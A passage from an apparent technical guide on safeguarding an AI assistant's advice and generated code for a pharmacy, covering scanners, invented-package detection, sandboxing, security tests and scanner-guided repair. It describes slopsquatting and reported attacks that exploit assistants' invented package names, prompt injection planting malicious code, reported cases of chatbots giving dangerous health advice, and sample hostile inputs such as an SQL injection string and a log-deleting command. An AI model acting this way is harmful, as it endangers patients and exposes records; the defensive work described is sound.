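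Proofs can remove some of the risk. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a formal specification of the policy, then a program that checks compliance and a proof in the language Lean that the program matches the specification. But the proof won't catch a rule that the model misread when writing the specification, so a pharmacist still has to compare the formal rules with the leaflet. That is realistic for a dozen dosing rules, but much less so for every sentence in a thousand leaflets.

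### Harmful advice from deployed assistants

In January 2026, the Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. Specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK said patients who followed the summaries' advice might not take in enough calories to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery.

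Checking the advice against a trusted reference on pancreatic cancer would have caught this error, because the advice directly contradicts the reference. A groundedness check might have missed it if the summary was faithful to general pages about healthy eating, which don't apply to these patients.

The investigation also criticised summaries that gave normal ranges for liver blood tests with little context. These numbers could be correct and still mislead, so the safeguard here is a list of facts the summary must include, such as how the range varies between patients. Google removed the summaries for certain searches, but Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* notes that slightly different wording, such as "LFT reference range", initially still produced one. Like a word list, blocking particular questions misses other wordings, whereas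 a check on the answer works however the user phrases the question.

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride, so he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3.

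Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so a check might accept the claim unless it also reads the question, which was about food. If the check had the question, a rule against recommending that people eat any substance not on an approved list would have blocked the answer. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, but their answers were incomplete.

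*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports a more recent case, in which a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman with epilepsy. The suit alleges that ChatGPT coached her to reduce her prescribed medicine. If the allegation is accurate, a simple rule could have stopped the advice. The rule would send any answer that suggests changing or stopping a prescribed medicine to a pharmacist or doctor before it reaches the user, and a judge screening answers could apply it without knowing anything about epilepsy.

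## Scanning generated code without running it

The pharmacy's staff run the assistant's scripts on real customer records. Static analysis can find many problems before anyone runs a script. But code can be unsafe in several ways, and a check for one of them may be useless for another:

| Question | Example in a pharmacy script |
|---|---|
| Does the code have a weakness? | It pastes a customer's name into a query, which allows SQL injection. |
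| Is it malicious? | It sends the prescriptions table to an unknown server. |
| Does it destroy something without being asked? | A member of staff wanted a list of duplicate records, and the script deletes them. |
| Does it expose a secret? | It contains the database password. |
| Does it depend on something that doesn't exist? | It imports a package that the model invented. |

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* distinguishes weaknesses that a model writes by accident from malicious code that an attacker plants through prompt injection. It assigns one tool to the first risk and three to the second.

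Whether code is malicious or destructive often depends on what the user wanted. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a script that encrypts someone's home directory, which could protect the files or hold them for ransom. A check for such code therefore needs the user's request as well as the code. For example, if a staff member asked to look something up, the pharmacy can flag any SQL statement other than `SELECT`.

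A full scan has seven steps:

1. Extract the code and commands from the reply.
2. Parse the code.
3. Search it for credentials.
4. Check every package against the registry.
5. Run pattern rules.
6. Trace untrusted data to the places where it could do harm (taint analysis).
7. Ask a model to review what remains.

The fast, predictable checks come first, and several later steps use the parser's results.

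### Commands outside the code blocks

Models usually put code in marked blocks, which software can extract easily. But a reply can also include a command in its prose, such as "If the script is slow, clear the old log first with `sqlite3 pharmacy.db "DELETE FROM access_log"`." The script itself may have no faults, but this command deletes the record of who looked at which prescriptions, and a scanner that reads only code blocks will miss it.

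Searching the whole reply for package names produces false positives. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for invented package names. An early version treated words such as "github" and "python" in ordinary sentences as package names. When a tester typed "Install requests, flask and pandas", it reported a package called "and". Restricting the search to code blocks removed most of the early alerts, but the detector now misses install commands in prose.

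A compromise is to search the prose for commands instead of names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) looked for `pip install`, the usual command for installing a Python package, anywhere in a response. The pharmacy could search for a short list of commands that install, download or delete things, such as `curl`, `rm` and `sqlite3`. A model would still have to catch instructions like "empty the log table first", which contain no command.

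The parser turns the extracted code into a tree of statements that shows which packages the code imports and which functions it calls. However, a Python parser treats an SQL query or shell command inside the script as an ordinary string, so those need their own parsers. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) found that static analysis tools missed most weaknesses in partial code, with a recall of only 6.3% for operating system command injection.

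### Passwords and keys

In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) found 82 hard-coded credentials in 567 Python snippets from seven coding tools. Many were secret keys that web applications use to sign session cookies, and anyone who can read the code can read those keys.

Secret scanners look for known formats, since many providers' keys start with a fixed prefix, and for variable names such as `password`. They can also measure how random a string looks, using its entropy in bits per character:

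H = −Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub> log₂ p<sub>c</sub>

Here p<sub>c</sub> is the share of the string's characters that are *c*. A string of identical letters scores 0, and a long random key in hexadecimal scores close to 4. The measure works poorly for short passwords because even a random string of eight characters can't score more than 3, while the password "pharmacy" scores 2.75.

A scanner for hard-coded passwords would catch `password = "pharmacy"` because of the variable's name, but would probably miss `connect("db1", "pharmacy")`. It may also flag harmless placeholders such as `api_key = "your-key-here"`. The usual fix for a hard-coded secret is to keep it in a configuration file that few people can read. If the password was real, its owner should also change it, because the chat log may still contain it.

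### Packages that the model invented

Python programmers install packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask models for code, collect the names of any packages in it that don't exist, and publish malware under those names. If a model later suggests one of those names to a programmer who installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

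In the founding study, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and compared the recommended packages with lists from the two registries. On average, 5.2% of packages from commercial models and 21.7% from open models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

The attack works only if models repeat the names they invent. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%.

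Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions referred to packages that don't exist, and 104 of the invented names came up in all five models. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make these rates too low. Smaller models can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports average rates of 18% to 48% for models from the DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families, with the larger models at the lower end.

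Users can also introduce a false package name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package that doesn't exist. Sixteen of 17 models responded as if it did, and one of them supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

The evidence of actual attacks is thinner:

- Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Most of the packages' contents remain unexamined. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.
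- The security company Aikido describes a harmless test package under an invented name, `huggingface-cli`, which got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. In January 2026, Aikido's Charlie Eriksen claimed another invented name, `react-codeshift`, that real AI agents were trying to run.
- In July 2026, Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reported that researchers had used the technique against popular AI assistants to run code remotely.

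A large npm campaign in August 2026 is weaker evidence of slopsquatting than its headlines suggest. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* says the package names appear to be either invented by AI or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) notes that many of them combine terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words, which looks more like a template than a list of models' mistakes. Blocking install scripts would not have been enough to stop the malware, because it also ran when a program imported the package.

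### Checking a package name

A basic check should skip modules that come with Python, such as `sqlite3`, then look up each remaining name in the package registry. PyPI returns 404 if a package doesn't exist and 200 if it does. Any other response, such as a server error, should count as unknown.

A package's import name can differ from the name used to install it. For example, `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`, so looking up "cv2" gives the wrong answer. Churilov's earlier versions counted many correct imports as invented packages, and fixing this and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth. The check therefore needs a table that translates import names into package names. It shouldn't apply the table to install commands, because `pip install cv2` fetches whatever package has that exact name, including an attacker's.

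A package that exists may still be the wrong one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package called `tabula`, but it formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`.

Raj and Sahu tried to catch such cases with a classifier that examines each existing package's name and registry entry. It relied mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the entry links to GitHub. They report that half of the 179 names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI. They call these squats or low-quality lookalikes, which is probably an overstatement, because at least 54 of these 90 flags were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which match the correct import names of well-known packages. If the names came from import statements, the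 code was using them correctly.

*Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, since the model can't have learned about it in training. A model with web search could know about a newer package, so a recent date should lead to a review rather than a rejection.

The pharmacy can use a simpler method because its staff scripts need only a few packages. A developer can approve a list of those packages and review any script that uses others.

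### Pattern rules and taint analysis on the pharmacy script

Here is the prescription lookup again, with the query now built by joining strings:

```
1  import sqlite3, sys
2  db = sqlite3.connect("pharmacy.db")
3  name = sys.argv[1]
4  query = "SELECT name, medicine FROM prescriptions WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
5  for row in db.execute(query):
6      print(row)
```

For comparison, here is the row-counting script from Rule 4's examples, which is acceptable although it also joins strings:

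```python
import sqlite3
db = sqlite3.connect("pharmacy.db")
for table in ["customers", "prescriptions"]:
    print(db.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM " + table).fetchone())
```

A pattern rule looks for code of a particular shape. One rule might flag any call to `execute` with a plus sign inside it, and a broader one might flag any string that starts with `SELECT` and has something joined to it:

| Check | Lookup script (breaks Rule 4) | Counting script (acceptable) |
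|---|---|---|
| Parser | No errors | No errors |
| Pattern: `execute\(.*\+` | No match | Flag |
| Pattern: `"SELECT .*" \+` | Flag, line 4 | Flag |
| Taint analysis | Flag, lines 3 to 5 | No flag |

The narrow pattern gets both scripts wrong. It misses the lookup script because the joining happens one line before the call to `execute`. The broad pattern catches the injection but also flags the harmless script. Tools such as Semgrep match patterns against the parsed code instead of the raw text, so comments and line breaks don't affect the results. A simple Semgrep rule can still miss a query that the script builds on an earlier line.

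Taint analysis follows the data. It starts with a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and a list of sinks, where that data could do harm. In the lookup script:

1. On line 3, `sys.argv[1]` is a source because whoever runs the script can type anything there. The variable `name` is now tainted.
2. On line 4, the script joins `name` to other text, so `query` is tainted too.
3. On line 5, `query` becomes the first argument of `execute`, which is a sink. The analyser reports the whole path.

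In the counting script, no source feeds the query, so there is nothing to report.

The corrected script replaces lines 4 and 5:

```python
query = "SELECT name, medicine FROM prescriptions WHERE name = ?"
for row in db.execute(query, (name,)):
```

The name is still tainted, but it now goes into the second argument of `execute`, which the database treats only as data. The analyser reports nothing, and the script can find O'Brien.

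The result depends on the lists. If the sources don't include database contents, the analyser will miss a script that reads a name from one table and pastes it into a query on another, which Rule 4 also forbids. Most tools also have a list of functions that make tainted data safe. The pharmacy must keep its staff's home-made apostrophe filters off this list, because Rule 4 doesn't accept them. When data passes through a function whose code isn't available, the analyser has to treat the result as either tainted or safe without knowing which is correct. Better tools make fewer of these errors, but Rice's theorem means that no tool can avoid them for every program.

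### A weakness with no pattern

The corrected script passes all of these checks, yet anyone who can run it can read any customer's prescriptions. The script needs a permission check before the query:

```python
if not may_view(current_user(), name):
    sys.exit("You don't have permission to view this record.")
```

Here `may_view` and `current_user` are functions that the pharmacy would have to write. A general pattern rule can't find the missing lines because the script contains nothing for it to match. Taint analysis doesn't help either, since the untrusted name never reaches a dangerous operation.

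The pharmacy could write its own rule requiring every script that reads the prescriptions table to call `may_view` first. This would catch a missing call, but not a call that checks the wrong customer. Staff who can edit the script can also delete the check, so the database should enforce the same permissions.

A reviewing model can look for missing access checks if it knows who should have access. The pharmacy can give it the request, the script and the access policy, then ask, "Who can run this script, and may all of them see everything it prints?" A specific question is probably better than "Is this code secure?" Morkonda and colleagues listed the weaknesses they wanted GPT-4o to find and asked it to give the line number and explain each one. GPT-4o reported 16 cases of missing authentication.

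### CodeShield

Meta's CodeShield scans code while an assistant is answering. Meta released it with its Llama 3 models and has since made it part of LlamaFirewall, a larger set of defences. CodeShield uses Semgrep rules and regular expressions to cover more than 50 weakness classes in eight languages. In 2023, Bhatt and colleagues listed the underlying detector's languages as C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust.

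Meta's *CodeShield* documentation describes two tiers of scanning. The first uses quick pattern matching and light static analysis. If it finds something suspicious, it sends the code to a more thorough second tier. In Meta's own products, the first tier settles about 90% of inputs, usually in under 70 milliseconds. The other 10% or so go to the second tier, and some of these take more than 300 milliseconds.

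PyPI's *CodeShield* page gives older, different figures: more than 98% of traffic needed no deeper scan, and nine in ten of the remaining scans finished within 450 milliseconds. The share that needs a deeper scan probably depends heavily on what users ask for, so a team should measure it on its own traffic. The page is for the standalone package, whose latest release on piwheels' *codeshield* page dates from April 2024, so a team that installs it may get old rules.

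CodeShield's listed languages don't include shell commands, so it can't be the pharmacy's only scanner. Palo Alto Networks' *Malicious Code Detection scans LLM-generated code snippets across multiple languages* describes a service that covers Shell and PowerShell, but the service scans for malicious code, not accidental weaknesses.

Bhatt and colleagues tested the detector on 50 hand-labelled outputs per language and measured 96% precision and 79% recall. The test favoured the detector, because the prompts came from code that it had already flagged. Other scanners did much worse on a harder test, *CASTLE* (2025), which used 250 small C programs. GitHub's CodeQL had 48% precision and 29% recall, and Semgrep had 34% and 23%. Scanners also miss most of the generated programs that successful exploits show to be insecure, according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026).

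Developers of such tools seldom publish comparable figures. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analysers for security, found only 39 papers that measured recall.

### How often generated code has weaknesses

A May 2026 study by Morkonda and colleagues compared seven tools: Claude 3, GPT-4o, Google Gemini, Perplexity, Phind-70B, Amazon CodeWhisperer and IBM watsonx. Each received the same 81 requests for Python code, such as a login page or a function that stores an uploaded image. The requests came from a dataset of tasks that tend to produce particular weaknesses, but didn't name those weaknesses.

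The researchers checked every snippet for 12 weakness types. CodeQL, which uses taint analysis, found no cases of six of them, so GPT-4o looked for those instead. These are the most common types, along with missing authentication:

| Weakness | Cases | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of sensitive information | 381 | CodeQL |
| Poorly protected credentials | 210 | GPT-4o |
| Unrestricted file upload | 130 | GPT-4o |
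| Hard-coded credentials | 82 | CodeQL |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 66 | CodeQL |
| SQL injection | 51 | GPT-4o |
| Missing authentication | 16 | GPT-4o |

The study counted 995 weaknesses. At least one appeared in 73% of CodeWhisperer's snippets and in 85% to 90% of those from each of the other tools. These rates don't apply to code in general, because the requests were chosen for their risk. The tools also date from around 2024.

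Debug mode alone accounts for about a quarter of the total. Many snippets started a web application with it on, which can let an attacker run code on the server if nobody turns it off. A pattern rule for `debug=True` would catch most of these cases. CodeWhisperer never turned debug mode on, which helps explain its lower rate.

The results for SQL injection are harder to interpret. CodeQL has a rule for it but found no cases, while GPT-4o reported 51. CodeQL may have missed them because a short snippet often doesn't show where the untrusted data enters. But GPT-4o may also have been too strict. In discussing these cases, the paper criticises some snippets for lacking further input checks even though they already used placeholders.

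More specific instructions sometimes helped. The researchers asked watsonx for a function that pings a web address. It wrote seven lines that passed the address straight to the operating system, so an attacker could add their own commands. When told to "validate and sanitize the input", it wrote 36 lines with proper checks.

The paper also concludes that models can identify weaknesses in code they have just written. The main evidence is that GPT-4o flagged 60 weaknesses in its own snippets. None of the other tools reviewed its own code, and the study doesn't report how many of GPT-4o's flags were correct or how many weaknesses it missed. Some snippets contained comments warning that the code was insecure, so the tools sometimes identified a problem but still generated the code. Having a model review its code after generating it is therefore worth trying, but the study doesn't show how much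 the pharmacy can rely on that review.

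## Running generated code in isolation and repairing what fails

Running a script can reveal what scanning it can't, such as whether it finds O'Brien or prints every customer's prescriptions. The pharmacy can't safely run untested code on its real database, so it needs a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where code can run without reaching real data or systems.

### Building the sandbox

Most sandboxes are containers, which have their own files and processes but share the host computer's operating system kernel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual routine: start a fresh container from a known image, run the code and destroy the container. With Docker, a common container tool, the pharmacy could test a script like this:

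```
docker run --rm --network none --memory 512m --cpus 0.5 --pids-limit 64 \
  --read-only --user 1000 -v "$PWD/test_copy:/work" -w /work \
  python:3.13 timeout 30 python run_tests.py
```

With the network off, the script can't send prescriptions to an unknown server or download a package. It can write only to `test_copy`, a folder that holds the script, its tests and a small database of invented customers. `timeout` stops the script after 30 seconds, which ends any endless loop. The limits on memory, processor time and number of processes match those in *AgentForge* (2026), a system in which several agents write and test software.

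The pharmacy should also compare the test database before and after the run. A lookup should change nothing, and a script that merges duplicate records should change only those records. *Sandlock* (2026), a lightweight sandbox for Linux, can capture a program's changes to files and show them to the user, who then commits or discards them.

Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. A microVM has its own kernel, so it is harder to escape from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* mentions a service whose microVMs start in under 200 milliseconds. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) used a lighter sandbox in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*. They warn that it doesn't protect as well as a hardened virtual machine and advise running it only on an isolated computer.

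### Functional tests and security tests

A functional test checks that the script does its job. A security test attempts something the script must not allow and checks that the attempt fails. Here are one of each for the prescription lookup, in a test database where O'Brien takes warfarin:

```python
import subprocess, sys

def run(name):
    return subprocess.run([sys.executable, "lookup.py", name],
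                          capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=5)

found = run("O'Brien")
print("functional:", found.returncode == 0 and "warfarin" in found.stdout)

attack = run("x' OR '1'='1")
print("security:", attack.stdout == "")
```

The pharmacy could add a functional test for Okafor, whose name has no apostrophe, and a security test that runs the script as a clerk who may not see prescriptions. Five versions of the script would give these results:

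| Script | Finds Okafor | Finds O'Brien | Prints nothing for the attack | Prints nothing for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the name to the query | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Deletes apostrophes, then joins | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Never prints anything | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Uses a placeholder | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Uses a placeholder and checks permission | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

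The script that never prints anything passes both security tests, so a security result means little unless the script also works. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) addresses this by checking that a test reaches the relevant code before sending the attack.

The tests in the last column catch the missing permission check, which no general scanner rule could find. But the script that deletes apostrophes passes the attack test, even though Rule 4 forbids its method. The pharmacy therefore needs both kinds of check.

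### What a pass shows

A script that passes its tests behaved correctly on the inputs tested, but functional tests alone are weak evidence of security. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 380,800 programs that 32 models wrote for tasks that involve a security risk without mentioning it. Among the newest flagship models from seven families, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

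Nearly every model produced code that was vulnerable to log injection. The code copied a user's message into a log without removing line breaks, which lets the user forge extra entries. A pharmacy script that records who looked at which prescription could easily have this flaw. Newer models were safer overall, but some did worse than older ones on particular weaknesses, so the pharmacy should rerun its tests whenever it changes the assistant's model.

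Code can pass an incomplete set of tests and still have a serious flaw. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs by Kimi-2.6 that reassemble fragments of network messages. All three passed every public test, yet 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs never checked for overlapping fragments, and no public test required them to reject such fragments.

Adding security tests narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Liang and colleagues gave models one set of functional and security tests and kept another set hidden. Depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one. One program that checked web addresses passed all the visible tests but failed on encoded characters and deeply nested subdomains.

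### Code that passes a scan and fails when run

In *Beyond Static Guarantees* (September 2026), Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo measured how often code that passes a scan is exploitable. They ran Semgrep and Bandit, a Python scanner, on 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, and 654 files produced no alerts.

An agent based on GPT-5.4-nano then examined each clean file five times and kept any weakness it reported in at least three runs. This gave 394 possible weaknesses in 235 files. A second agent wrote attacks for each weakness and ran them in containers with no network access and 256 MB of memory. It confirmed a weakness in 83 files, or 12.7% of the clean ones. Counting partial evidence raises the total to 95 files, or 14.5%.

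Six of the confirmed weaknesses were cases of missing authorization, a type that neither scanner reported anywhere in the collection. The most common type was uncontrolled use of memory or processor time, which is often easier to notice when the program is running.

These percentages don't predict the rate for a pharmacy's scripts. RedCode, a dataset of deliberately risky code, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. In the only dataset built from curated programming tasks, the agent confirmed two of 37 candidates. The same model both proposed and confirmed the weaknesses, and no person checked its verdicts. It confirmed all 29 cases in two categories of weak random numbers, where the attack often only had to show that a generator wasn't meant for cryptography. But nobody attacked the 419 files in which the first agent found nothing, so the true number of weaknesses could be higher.

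The agents used 96 million tokens and took almost 29 hours, while the scanners took 77 seconds. Attacking every script this way would be wasteful, but it may be worthwhile for scripts that handle sensitive records.

A scanner can also estimate the overall share of secure programs accurately while misjudging many individual programs. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reports a human review of 1,080 generated samples, which found 61% secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but its verdict was correct for only 65% of the samples. CodeQL's verdict was correct for 61%, the same as if it had called every sample secure.

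### How much scanner alerts reveal

An imperfect scanner might still help a model write safer code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* tested this in November 2026 with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers used three Python benchmarks, each with a measure of security that didn't depend on the scanners:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 programming tasks with functional and security tests.
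- BaxBench asks for web applications. The researchers used 84 of its tasks, ran each application in a container and attacked it with live exploits.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, selected because scanners tend to flag the solutions. GPT-5.1 judged whether each program worked and was secure, and the researchers compared its security verdicts with those of two experts.

They first checked how well alerts from Semgrep and Bandit identified insecure code. These are the results for DeepSeek's working programs:

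| Benchmark | Insecure | Flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure | Insecure programs that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the working but insecure programs across the three models. On BaxBench, attackers could exploit 38.6% of DeepSeek's flagged applications and 41.0% of all its working applications, so an alert did not help predict whether an application was exploitable. On RiskyPy, the scanners caught most insecure programs, but only because they flagged nearly every program.

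### Feeding an alert back to the model

The researchers invented two methods that interrupt the model while it is writing. Both run Semgrep after each completed line if the code so far is valid Python. For example, a rule might flag line 4 of the prescription lookup, where the script joins the customer's name to the query.

With *Steering*, the system deletes line 4 and anything after it. It adds the alert and a recommendation, such as "use a placeholder", to the end of the user's message, and the model continues from line 3. If the same alert comes back, the model restarts the script from the beginning. The system allows up to five rollbacks.

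*Comment* puts the warning in the code. The model writes a comment before each block saying what it will do next. After an alert, the system goes back to the latest of these comments, adds another that starts "I will avoid this issue" and includes the scanner's message, and lets the model continue.

Two methods repair a program after it is written. In FDSP, the model reads a report from the scanner Bandit, proposes several fixes and tries each until Bandit reports no problems. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its own code without a scanner. The researchers capped both at five rounds.

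DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy, the benchmark most favourable to scanners, were as follows:

| Method | Works | Judged secure | Both | Output tokens, relative to no guidance | Time, relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8 | 8.0 |
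| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3 | 18.0 |

Steering raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, nearly as much as FDSP, with less than a fifth of the tokens. It wasn't faster, though, because running the scanner after every line takes time. Self-Refine did almost as well without a scanner. Much of the improvement may therefore come from prompting the model to review its code.

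No method significantly improved either Qwen model on any benchmark, and none significantly improved DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus or BaxBench. The type of fix also mattered. Replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one takes a small local change, and Steering's repairs for that alert did more good than harm with two of the three models. Removing Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek often managed this, but the Qwen models broke programs far more often than they fixed them. Using a placeholder in a query is also a small change, so it is probably a good candidate for automatic repair.

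### When the model obeys the wrong alert

BaxBench requires each web application to listen on the network address 0.0.0.0, which lets programs outside the container connect to it. Semgrep has a rule against this setting because it can expose an application unintentionally. Steering prompted the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

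For DeepSeek, this reduced the share of applications that attackers could exploit from 32.1% to 22.2%, but many applications resisted attack only because nobody could connect to them. The share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that was both functional and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

A model may break code to satisfy a false alarm that a developer would often ignore. The researchers therefore recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model sees them. For example, if a staff member asks for a script that deletes duplicate records, the pharmacy shouldn't send the model an alert that scripts must not delete anything.

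### Measuring a repair with the scanner that guided it

A team might judge such a system by how many working programs no longer trigger an alert. By that measure, Steering raised DeepSeek's success rate on RiskyPy by 47 percentage points, from 10.0% to 57.1%. The gain was about 12 points when measured by the independent judge's verdicts.

Part of the difference comes from false alarms. Before any guidance, 52.5% of the programs were functional and secure, but only 10.0% were functional and free of alerts. Rewriting a safe program to silence a false alarm raises the scanner's score without making the program safer. The score also misses weaknesses that no rule covers, and it counts a repair as a success if the model removes the flagged pattern but leaves the program exploitable in another way.

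The researchers compared four scanner-guided methods (Comment, Steering and two versions of FDSP) across the three models on RiskyPy. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. The share of programs that worked and were secure, according to the independent judge, rose significantly in only two.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues found an even larger gap in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (January 2026), which audited three methods for making models write secure code. CodeQL rated 64.8% to 98.5% of the outputs secure, but only 3.0% to 13.3% of the same outputs passed tests of both security and function. Between 37% and 60% didn't work at all, and a program that doesn't work can easily avoid every pattern a scanner looks for. The models were small or old, so the low success rates don't describe current assistants, but a scanner that rates broken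 code as secure would mislead a team using any model.

### Repairing from failed tests

A failed test is usually better evidence than an alert because it shows a specific input producing the wrong result. Liang and colleagues ran 465 generated programs against visible tests. When a program failed, the model received up to two of the failures, with security failures first, and could revise the program up to twice.

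Of the 252 programs that the model revised, 80 went from failing the hidden tests to passing all of them. No program that had passed all the tests failed after revision. Eight others stopped working, but they were already insecure. When the model received all the raw error messages instead, it repaired 83 programs and caused three passing ones to fail, so the format of the feedback made little difference. The study covers only 31 distinct tasks.

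Repairing code only to pass functional tests can make it less secure. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, attacks on web protocol programs written by MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests, and 42% of the time when it repaired its code until every functional test passed.

Security repairs can also be too strict and reject valid input. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, describe a function that stores values in web page headers. A model given general descriptions of security weaknesses correctly blocked line breaks, which an attacker could use to add headers. But it also rejected any language setting that listed more than one language, and browsers routinely send several.

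Their system, SecGent, has a simple safeguard against both problems. Before writing any code, a model writes one functional test and one security test, and the system then freezes them so that nobody can adjust a test to suit the program. If *f* and *s* are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the system replaces the old program with a new one only if

f<sub>new</sub> ≥ f<sub>old</sub> and s<sub>new</sub> ≥ s<sub>old</sub>, with at least one of them strictly greater.

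The system would therefore discard a repair that fixes the injection but can no longer find O'Brien, if the old script could. Each program gets at most two repair attempts, and every test run uses a fresh container. If the tests themselves don't run properly, the result is inconclusive.

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, SecGent raised the share of programs that passed separate functional and security tests from 81.2% to 92.1%. Repair accounted for at most about half of this gain. The rest came from giving the model descriptions of weaknesses relevant to its task before it wrote the code.

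### When experts disagree about what is secure

To validate the guidance study's judge for RiskyPy, two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, labeled the same 50 programs as secure or insecure. They agreed on 33 (66%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.361. GPT-5.1 agreed with each engineer more often (74% and 72%) than the engineers agreed with each other.

The two engineers differed mostly in strictness. One called 30 programs secure and the other 17, and the first was more lenient in 15 of their 17 disagreements. The F1 score between their "insecure" labels is 0.68, well below the 0.9 that Chakrabarti and colleagues required.

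A pass mark such as "at least half of the assistant's scripts must be secure" therefore needs a definition of "secure". The same 50 programs would pass with the engineer who rated 60% of them secure and fail with the one who rated 34% secure. The pharmacy can avoid much of this disagreement by naming the behaviour it wants to prevent, for example "no input on this list may make the script print another customer's record". Two engineers should then agree on whether a script passed, even if they might disagree about whether the list is long enough.

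Comparing two versions of an assistant is safer than relying on absolute scores, as long as the same judge scores both. Even then, a small difference may depend on how strict the judge is.

### When to repair, warn or withhold

The pharmacy could apply these rules in order, before staff see a script:

1. *Withhold without repair* if the script attempts something in the sandbox that the request didn't call for, such as connecting to a server or changing a table during a lookup. A developer should investigate, because the cause may be a prompt injection that would also affect a rewrite.
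2. *Withhold* if the tests couldn't run, and treat the script as untested.
3. *Repair* if a test fails, if the script breaks one of the pharmacy's own high-severity rules, or if an alert has a small local fix that doesn't conflict with the request. Allow two attempts, rerun every test and scan after each, and keep a new version only if it fixes something and still passes everything the old one passed.
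4. *Withhold* if a test still fails after the second attempt or the script still breaks a high-severity rule.
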